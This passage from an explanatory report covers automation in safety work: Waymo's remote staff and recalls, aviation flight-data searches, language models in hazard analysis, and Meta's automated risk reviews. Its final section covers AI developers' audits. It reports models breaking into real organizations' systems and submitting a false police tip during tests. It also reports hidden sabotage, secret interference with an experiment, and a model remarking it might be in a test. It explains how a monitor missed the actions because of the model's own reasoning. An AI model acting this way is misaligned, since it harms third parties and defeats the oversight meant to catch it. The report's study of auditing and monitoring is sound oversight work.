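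Waymo analyses its own record, although other researchers can check the public crash reports. There is strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes on the city streets where they have driven most. The evidence about deaths is weaker, and Waymo can't use the simple no-failure formula because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

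### What remote staff decide

Waymo's remote staff don't normally steer or brake. When a car encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it sends them a question or a request for a suggested route. The software then determines how the car drives. The remote worker is in the loop while the car waits for an answer, but no human watches that car continuously the rest of the time.

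Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That works if few cars need help at once, but a hazard that affects the whole fleet can overwhelm the team. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city, and many cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing intersections. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars added to the congestion.

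Remote workers can also give the wrong answer. Federal investigators examined a January 2026 incident in Austin in which a Waymo stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's warning signals were on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the signals were on. The car had detected the bus and was ready to wait, so the worker's answer made the outcome worse.

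### The recalls and inquiries of 2026

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was running across its fleet. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

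Freeway construction zones caused a similar problem. Waymo's cars drove into active work zones in May 2026, and a recall followed in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

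California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Another car had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city.

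Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for the closed lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had fixed the hand signal problem before filing that recall. It had no final fix for the closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways.

These events don't contradict Waymo's crash figures, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the incidents caused no crashes. But they show that the figures are of little use for judging a rare situation on a different kind of road. Measuring the danger from collisions would have meant waiting for cars to hit road workers. The regulator was right to act on the near misses, especially since an earlier correction had failed. Keeping the cars off freeways is a more certain remedy than another software update, though it makes the service less useful.

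### Who answers for a driverless car

When a person supervises the car, courts can divide the blame. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

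With nobody driving, responsibility shifts towards the company, but the rules depend on the place and the kind of case.

- For traffic offences, Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator. In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law.
- For injuries, American victims generally sue under state negligence and product liability law. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the fleet, which makes it the obvious defendant. Responsibility would be harder to settle for a privately owned car whose owner had skipped a repair or an update.
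- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives itself and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for its driving. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

Criminal law is harder to apply, because prosecutors usually need to show that a particular person was reckless or negligent. They can more easily prosecute a company for what it does after a crash. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, misjudged the type of collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid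 a $500,000 criminal fine.

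## Looking for hazards in records, designs and products, 2018 to 2026

Terrain warnings, automatic brakes and safety drivers deal with hazards seconds before someone could get hurt. Other safety staff have weeks or months to search the records of ordinary flights, analyse designs before anyone builds them, and review software features before launch. They have time to check a machine's findings before acting on them, so they rarely face the sudden takeovers that caused trouble in cockpits and test cars.

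### Flight data and crew reports

US airlines have too few accidents to learn much from them alone, so they also study flights that ended safely. Under the Flight Operations Quality Assurance programme, airlines analyse the data their aircraft record. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots and other staff report hazards and their own mistakes, largely without fear of punishment. Airlines also pool anonymised data in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). According to the National Academies, by 2018 the US regulator could use these programmes to search data from airlines responsible for over 80% of the country's commercial operations.

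Airlines usually search flight data with preset limits. For example, an airline might flag any aircraft that, below 1,000 feet, descends faster than 1,000 feet a minute or flies more than 20 knots above its target speed. Software compares every flight with the limits, and analysts examine the ones it flags. Pilots can easily understand such limits, and counts of flagged flights reveal trends, such as a runway where fast approaches are becoming common. But somebody has to think of each hazard in advance, and a flight can be hazardous without exceeding any limit.

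Suppose an aircraft on approach is rather fast and high, late in extending its flaps and low on engine power. Each of these four measurements is 2.5 standard deviations from the airline's average, and any single measurement is that far off on about one flight in 80. Limits set at three standard deviations would flag nothing. A combined method could add the squares of the four deviations, giving 4 × 2.5² = 25. If the measurements varied independently and followed a bell curve, only about one flight in 20,000 would score that high. But they are related, because a pilot who is too high often reduces power, so practical methods learn from past flights which combinations are normal.

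Unusual flights are not necessarily dangerous. In this example, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would get about 18 such scores a year by chance. Stephens, Prinzel and colleagues warn in *Research and Technology Challenges for Human Data Analysts* that a statistically significant pattern may have little operational value. They describe a 2021 study in which software found unusual flights and the events leading up to them, and aviation experts judged which ones mattered. They consider the combination effective but give no miss or false alarm rates, so the example shows that the method can work but not how often.

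Searching for unusual patterns can also miss hazards that a preset limit would catch. If most crews approach a certain runway too fast, a fast approach there looks normal. Airlines therefore need both methods.

Some useful findings come from simple counts. In the archive of cockpit observations that Stephens and colleagues cite, crews mismanaged 13% of unexpected aircraft malfunctions, meaning the malfunction led to a crew error. Further analysis showed that many crews on one fleet had not used their quick reference handbook properly. The 13% figure also qualifies NASA's earlier comparison of malfunctions with accidents, which counted nearly every malfunction as a success for the pilots.

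### The in-time safety system

Airlines and regulators that analyse flight data this way typically wait months for the data, then spend more months or years identifying a problem and introducing a solution. In 2018, the National Academies recommended an "in-time aviation safety management system" that would continuously monitor the national airspace, assess the data, and recommend or start a response. NASA had called its version "real-time", but the Academies' committee preferred "in-time" because some parts would respond within seconds while others would look for trends over hours or days.

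The proposed system would cover risks that call for action before or during a flight, such as delaying a departure for a repair. Existing programmes would still handle changes to pilot training and aircraft design. The system also would not predict sudden equipment failures, such as an engine breaking apart.

NASA divided the development into three periods.

| Period | Monitoring and assessing | Mitigating |
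|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2025 | Tools that detect hazards and alert people in one part of the system, such as the airspace near one airport | Decision support for simple operations, such as small drones over unpopulated areas |
| 2025 to 2035 | More integrated detection, alerting and prediction across the national airspace | The first reliable support for choosing responses in more complex operations |
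| 2035 to 2045 | Fully integrated detection and assessment of threats | Systems that plan, evaluate and carry out responses as conditions change |

This plan mostly follows the order in NASA's table of maturity levels. Machines first detect hazards and alert people, then help choose responses, and finally carry out responses to complex threats. Because the plan is a forecast, it isn't evidence that safety work moves to machines in that order.

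The work was still at an early stage when the first period ended. NASA researchers describe it in *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today for the Safe Air Transportation System of Tomorrow* (2025), an article for the Air Line Pilots Association. At one airline, the researchers were using algorithms to analyse what leads to unstable approaches and how crews decide to abandon a landing. They were also developing software to read crew reports and helping to define the architecture of ASIAS 3.0, a new version of the shared database. Most aviation safety data was still in separate collections that took analysts considerable effort to combine. Detecting hazards across the whole national airspace by 2035 depends on solving that problem.

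Faster analysis may also conflict with anonymity. Crews report their mistakes partly because the programmes protect them. But an airline can't warn a particular crew before its next flight without knowing whose data it has. The National Academies note that organisations can't collect some data on people's performance quickly, or at all, partly because of privacy concerns. A system that made pilots less willing to report could lose some of the information it needs.

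### What analysts and regulators keep

Human analysts currently do most of the monitoring, assessing and deciding in airline safety management. In the future system that Stephens and colleagues describe, software could do an initial risk analysis, raise an alert when risk passes a threshold and sometimes start a mitigation automatically. The analyst would still make the final decision on how serious a risk is. Prinzel, Krois and colleagues say in *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* that people and machines may come to share responsibility for monitoring, assessment, mitigation and assurance (checking that the safety measures work as intended).

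Analysts may find it hard to exercise their authority. Stephens and colleagues expect that analysts may find it impossible to fully understand how the software reaches its results, and may have to trust it more. An analyst can still check a flagged flight against the original records without understanding the algorithm, but nobody checks unflagged flights unless the airline also reviews a random sample. Checking also requires knowledge of both aviation and data science. In earlier NASA projects, data scientists took about 6 to 12 months to learn enough about aviation data to apply their methods properly.

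The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the human user keeps. Its 2024 guidance has six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
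| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but can alert the user to step in | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no supervision | None |

A tool that picks out unusual flights would be level 1A, and one that recommends a response would be level 1B. EASA expects more safeguards as the AI gains authority, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on this guidance. The scale is sensible for regulating actions, but it can understate the influence of a level 1 system. An analyst with full authority may still accept its wrong assessment because of automation bias.

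### Analysing one component

Engineers also look for hazards in designs, before any flight or crash data exists. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system. They work out how each control action could be unsafe and write constraints to prevent that. The method is useful for software because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed.

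Consider the controller that tells an electric car's motor how hard to drive the wheels. STPA asks four questions about its command.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The car loses power while crossing a junction |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The car moves forward while waiting at a pedestrian crossing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Power arrives after the gap in traffic has closed |
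| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car keeps accelerating after the driver releases the pedal |

For the pedestrian crossing, engineers might require the controller to cut power within 200 milliseconds of the driver pressing the brake. They can test that constraint, unlike a general requirement that the system be safe.

Carmakers also have to decide how much protection each hazard needs. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) explains that the results range from QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. When none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding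 them. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing two metres in front of the car when it starts accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes after 0.8 seconds and slows the car at 8 metres per second squared stops it after 1.3 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard after one second needs 2.06 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The controllability rating is 3 if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, 2 if between 90% and 99% could, and 1 if at least 99% could.

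If severity is 2 and exposure is 3, those controllability ratings give levels B, A and QM. A difference of a few tenths of a second in drivers' reaction times can therefore determine whether the hazard gets any special safety requirements.

### Language models as hazard analysts

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this same fault, using 3,000 cases in which a car's motor or engine produced unintended force. The cases came from real industrial projects and varied in road layout, weather, speed and the people nearby. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses. Two more reviewed each one, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled their differences. Nine language models then analysed 1,000 of the cases, with three solved examples to guide each answer.

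| Task | Best result, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Name the people at risk | 1.00 |
| Explain how the hazardous event unfolds | 0.20 |
| Rate severity | 0.51 |
| Rate controllability | 0.22 |
| Reach the right safety level | 0.26 |

Another language model graded the first two tasks by comparing the answers with the engineers' versions, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts. The other three results are macro-F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms in each category and weight rare and common categories equally.

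Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating risks. Their doubts about rating risks are well supported, but their support for using the models to explore hazards needs more caution, because the models scored only 0.20 for explaining the event and often left out the details that made a situation dangerous. An engineer might not notice that the main cause is missing from a fluent description that includes the right people.

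Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to rate level A, B and C cases as QM, the most dangerous mistake. The share of these cases wrongly rated QM rose from 15% to 41%. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 11% to 39%. The most accurate result, 53% of safety levels correct, came from a model that reasoned in writing. But QM cases are common in the collection, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing QM more often. A carmaker that looked only at accuracy could pick a model that misses more of the serious hazards.

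The test covers one kind of fault and asks for one hazardous event per case, so it can't show how many false hazards a model would add to an open-ended list. Newer models may do better. The test is still stronger evidence than engineers' opinions of a tool. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes LASAR, which suggests the same three ratings and explains them. Safety engineers found LASAR useful in a small case study, but that doesn't show that its ratings are correct.

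Results for STPA look better, partly because researchers measured something different. In an early trial, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), an analyst asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Diemert and Weber judged that its answers could help. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses with human analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. In a single session, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the human analysts had not listed, but missed some that they had. Over repeated sessions, it found everything on the human lists and more. The best results came when experts reviewed and organised the answers between steps.

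Repeated sessions therefore reduced misses but took more of the experts' time. Finding every item on a human list doesn't make the list complete. Language models can produce many extra items, but each is useful only if it describes a real hazard.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for each of the four STPA questions about every control action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one, checking 183 would take about 30 hours.

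Tetteh and colleagues also list mistakes that such tools make, including citing safety standards that don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test. They gave the model 21 specific principles, such as not inventing sources and writing measurable constraints. On 20 prompts designed to provoke mistakes, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This is good evidence for specific instructions, but the score measures how carefully the tool behaves and doesn't show what share of real hazards it finds.

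### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has moved assessment to machines on a much larger scale. The company reviews new features for risks such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of false information. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews, and a feature could not reach billions of users until they approved it. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews.

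Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, the team immediately gets an automated decision that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team must confirm that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team asks for a review, but manual review is no longer the default.

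Critics told Allyn and Bond that faster launches with less scrutiny would let more harm through. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Allyn and Bond add that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

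Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write down decisions in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and a system applies them. Issues the rules don't cover go to a person.

Sherman's account and the leaked documents can both be accurate. When people write a rule and software applies it to a new feature, they have decided how to treat that type of feature, but perhaps nobody has considered the feature itself. In this report's terms, the reviewers have moved from "in the loop" to "over the loop". That works well for data deletion, where the requirement rarely depends on the details of the feature.

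The system works less well when the danger depends on how people will use a product. For example, a feature might show users which friends are nearby. A questionnaire would probably ask whether the feature uses location data, and the system would then require consent and a deletion date. But an abusive former partner could also use the feature to find someone. Because the system depends on the product team's answers, this risk may be missed if no question covers it and the team doesn't think of it.

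In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the automated process was more accurate. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (2026), Protti says that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. He describes manual processes as the fallback and says that outcomes have improved, but gives no error rates.

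An audit could supply them. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed a month. If the company automated 90% of those reviews, the system would make 1,620 decisions a month. If auditors checked a random 100 of them and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%, by the formula for driverless cars in the previous section. The system could still be getting nearly 50 decisions a month wrong.

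Outside evidence about the results is indirect. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40%, and that the number of new or updated features reaching users rose by 36% over a year. If the two figures cover the same period, incidents per feature hardly changed. The incident count also includes failures unrelated to risk reviews, so it is weak evidence for either side.

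Meta has published comparisons of AI and people in content moderation. The company said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees said that the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. Even if Meta's averages are right, they may not apply to product review, where reviewers have to predict harm that hasn't happened yet rather than compare an existing post with a written rule.

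### New hazards or more of the known ones

So far, machines seem mainly to find more hazards of familiar kinds. Meta describes its automation as identifying "known risks and mitigations". When experts decide a new case, the company turns their decision into a requirement for later products, so people still identify new types of risk and the system looks for them when they recur.

ChatGPT found unsafe actions that the human analysts had not listed, but STPA's four questions already define the types of unsafe action to look for. Tetteh and colleagues tested their tool on its own design. The stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles for the tool's analyses and all eight for how it should operate, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. This test measures how well the models rediscover hazards that people have already written down, which is useful for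 checking an analysis but gives little evidence of whether they can find anything new.

Searches of aviation records provide better evidence of new findings. Stephens and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which software grouped reports of aircraft flying too close together, without preset topics, and detected previously unknown recurring behaviours or conditions. Grouping reports by their wording can also produce obvious results. In another analysis, the groups the software separated most consistently included maintenance reports and reports of smoke or fumes in the cabin, possibly because they use distinctive words.

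Finding known hazards more reliably would still prevent a lot of harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's operators routinely saw pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, but the car's software couldn't predict that they would. A reviewer with a list of ordinary pedestrian behaviour could have found that flaw.

Testing whether a language model can find a new kind of hazard is hard because its training data may already contain the answer. A model's warning about relying on one sensor in a design like the 737 MAX's may come from what investigators wrote after the crashes. A fair test would need hazards that nobody had described publicly when the model was trained.

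## Finding dangerous behaviour in AI models, 2022 to 2026

AI developers also search their own products for hazards. They run a model in many situations and examine the transcripts, which record what it wrote and did. They have to test it this way because a language model learns its behaviour from data, and engineers can't tell what it will do by studying its design or code. The job has five steps: proposing what to test, running the tests, reading the transcripts, judging how serious the findings are, and deciding whether to release the model.

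### Red teaming in 2022

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid 324 people to try to get harmful answers from its chatbots. The participants produced nearly 39,000 conversations and rated their own success. Other people who reviewed a sample often disagreed about which attempts had worked.

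*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, automated most of the work. One language model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged about 18,000 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. People still chose what counted as a failure. A classifier trained to spot offensive language won't flag a polite reply that reveals someone's phone number, so the researchers set up separate searches for leaked personal data.

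### Auditing agents and planted problems

Once models could run commands and use software, asking them single questions no longer tested much of what they could do. Developers therefore built auditing agents, AI models that play the user, simulate the tools and hold long conversations with the model being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed "alignment assessment", a search for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions.

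| Step | Human red teaming, 2022 | Automated red teaming, 2022 | Auditing agents, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose what to test | Paid testers | Researchers choose the harm, a model writes the questions | Researchers write scenarios, the agent develops them |
| Run the tests | Paid testers | Model | Agent |
| Read the transcripts | Testers and reviewers | Classifier | Models, with people reading a selection |
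| Judge severity | Testers and reviewers | Classifier and researchers | Models give scores, people draw conclusions |
| Decide on release | Developer's staff | Developer's staff | Developer's staff |

Developers can measure how often an auditor misses problems by training a model to misbehave, then asking the auditor to investigate it without knowing how it was trained. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of researchers found a model's hidden goal. The fourth team, which had only an ordinary user's access, did not. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI agent on the same problem. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. An agent built to explore more broadly found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models.

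Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an agent alone and with a person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign models for comparison. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote summary reports. On its own, it exposed one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who used its results identified all three within two hours and judged neither benign model to be a likely saboteur.

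The agent had usually recognized the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined them. Suppose the average transcript scores 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour, and 20 of the 2,100 contain clear sabotage and score 10. Those 20 raise the average by only about 0.07, which is easy to miss when the benign models also sometimes misbehave. The human auditor instead read the transcripts with the highest scores. Reading all of them would have left him about three seconds for each, so he also depended on the agent's ranking.

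This is good evidence that a person and an agent can work better together than the agent does alone. It is weaker evidence that audits would catch a dangerous model, because Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both.

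### Judging severity and deciding on release

A low rate of bad behaviour can reflect the choice of test as much as the model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers proposed scenarios, an auditing agent ran them, an OpenAI model sorted the transcripts into categories, and people reviewed them. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a simulated experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 20 runs each. The no-failure calculation used for driverless cars shows that a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 14%. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have led other models to interfere.

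Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. This makes severity harder to judge, because a model may act differently when it treats a situation as a possible test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated flags on faulty training exercises as false alarms, which left those exercises in use for longer. During a month-long freeze on changes that began in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of its exercises for problems. If 10% of exercises were faulty, and a monitor caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, about 64% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers therefore had much less reason to distrust a flag than people looking for very rare hazards would have.

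People also decide which version of a model to release. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it couldn't legitimately complete a task. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on Anthropic's evaluations, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse.

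The choice was defensible because the measured gap was small. But a later test, which scored how far models twist evidence to justify their actions, showed a clearer benefit from such training. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records, using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it reported three incidents. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest to April.

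The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an AI evaluation organization that was preparing an outside review. A scan of this set turned up a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude broke into real organizations' systems while trying to complete simulated hacking exercises. In all four incidents, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside company had built all four tests.

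Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.
3. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

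People couldn't have done the second step, because at five minutes a transcript it would have taken about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 working years. Some transcripts also record much longer runs, and those in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but it is weak evidence of how often the search misses incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

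Reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts wouldn't establish the miss rate either. If people read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 transcripts contained one, so there could still be more than 400,000 that did. Planting varied examples of serious misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts would give a better estimate, as it does for auditing agents.

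### Searching only where people point

The January incident escaped the July search because of where the search looked. A scan identified the incident once staff had the right transcripts. If a search covers a share *c* of the real incidents and misses a share *m* of those it covers, its overall miss rate is

1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, so its overall miss rate was at least 25%, even if it missed nothing in the transcripts it covered. A better model would have lowered the miss rate within those transcripts (*m*) but would not have changed the coverage (*c*), because people had decided which transcripts to include. The gap was found by people doing another job.

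Anthropic's tests before release had a similar gap. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. After the incidents, Anthropic built such a test, which an auditing agent ran in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The agent was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates probably overstate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But the problem was easy to find once people had thought of the situation.

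Outside testers can supply situations that a developer hasn't considered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in which the Institute's testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and that the model's actions affected real people and organizations.

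### Actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, this time during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around restrictions on data
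- evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. The company judged that the cases had done minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. They don't contradict the result of the large search, which was about incidents as severe as those break-ins.

One incident took more than two months to detect. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and,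 by most accounts, told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

On those dates, detection took 72 days and reporting took nine, so faster reporting would have removed only a small part of the delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that laws requiring companies to report AI incidents apply only once a company knows about an incident, so a company that doesn't look has nothing to report.

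The task instructions also had a gap. According to Bot Mutiny, they barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that checked only those rules could have let the false tip through. Anthropic says its new blocking tools stopped all the disclosed cases when it tested them. That is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop cases nobody has found yet. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which protects real websites even from behaviour that its monitors don't recognize.

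### A classifier that acts before anyone looks

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. On 31 August, it announced a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

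The classifier monitors, assesses and mitigates on its own, and a person judges the case afterwards, which doesn't fit the idea that machines act last. As with a reactor trip, acting unnecessarily does little harm. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time, but waiting for a person could let the model reach somebody else's system. People still decide whether to release a model, where a mistake in either direction has serious consequences.

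Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the earlier break-ins, the same cases that had led the company to build the monitors.

### Inspectors with the same blind spots

A search for misbehaviour by Claude used Claude itself to do most of the reading. Critics can argue that models with similar training will make similar mistakes, so a model inspecting another may accept the same excuses that misled the model it inspects.

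Anthropic's own results support this objection. During its break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later ran an existing monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, over the transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Because of the written reasoning, the monitor had treated the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers gave it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

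Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor caught an internal research model largely because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises a flag, which would reduce misses but probably increase false alarms.

Mythos 5 was able to recognize much of the evidence it had missed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. A copy of a model used as an inspector can therefore catch the original's error if it sees the evidence without the original's interpretation of it.

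The same explanation also misled people. Anthropic's July report said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. Replacing the machine inspector with a person would not have been enough in this case. The next section discusses how much human and model errors overlap in general.

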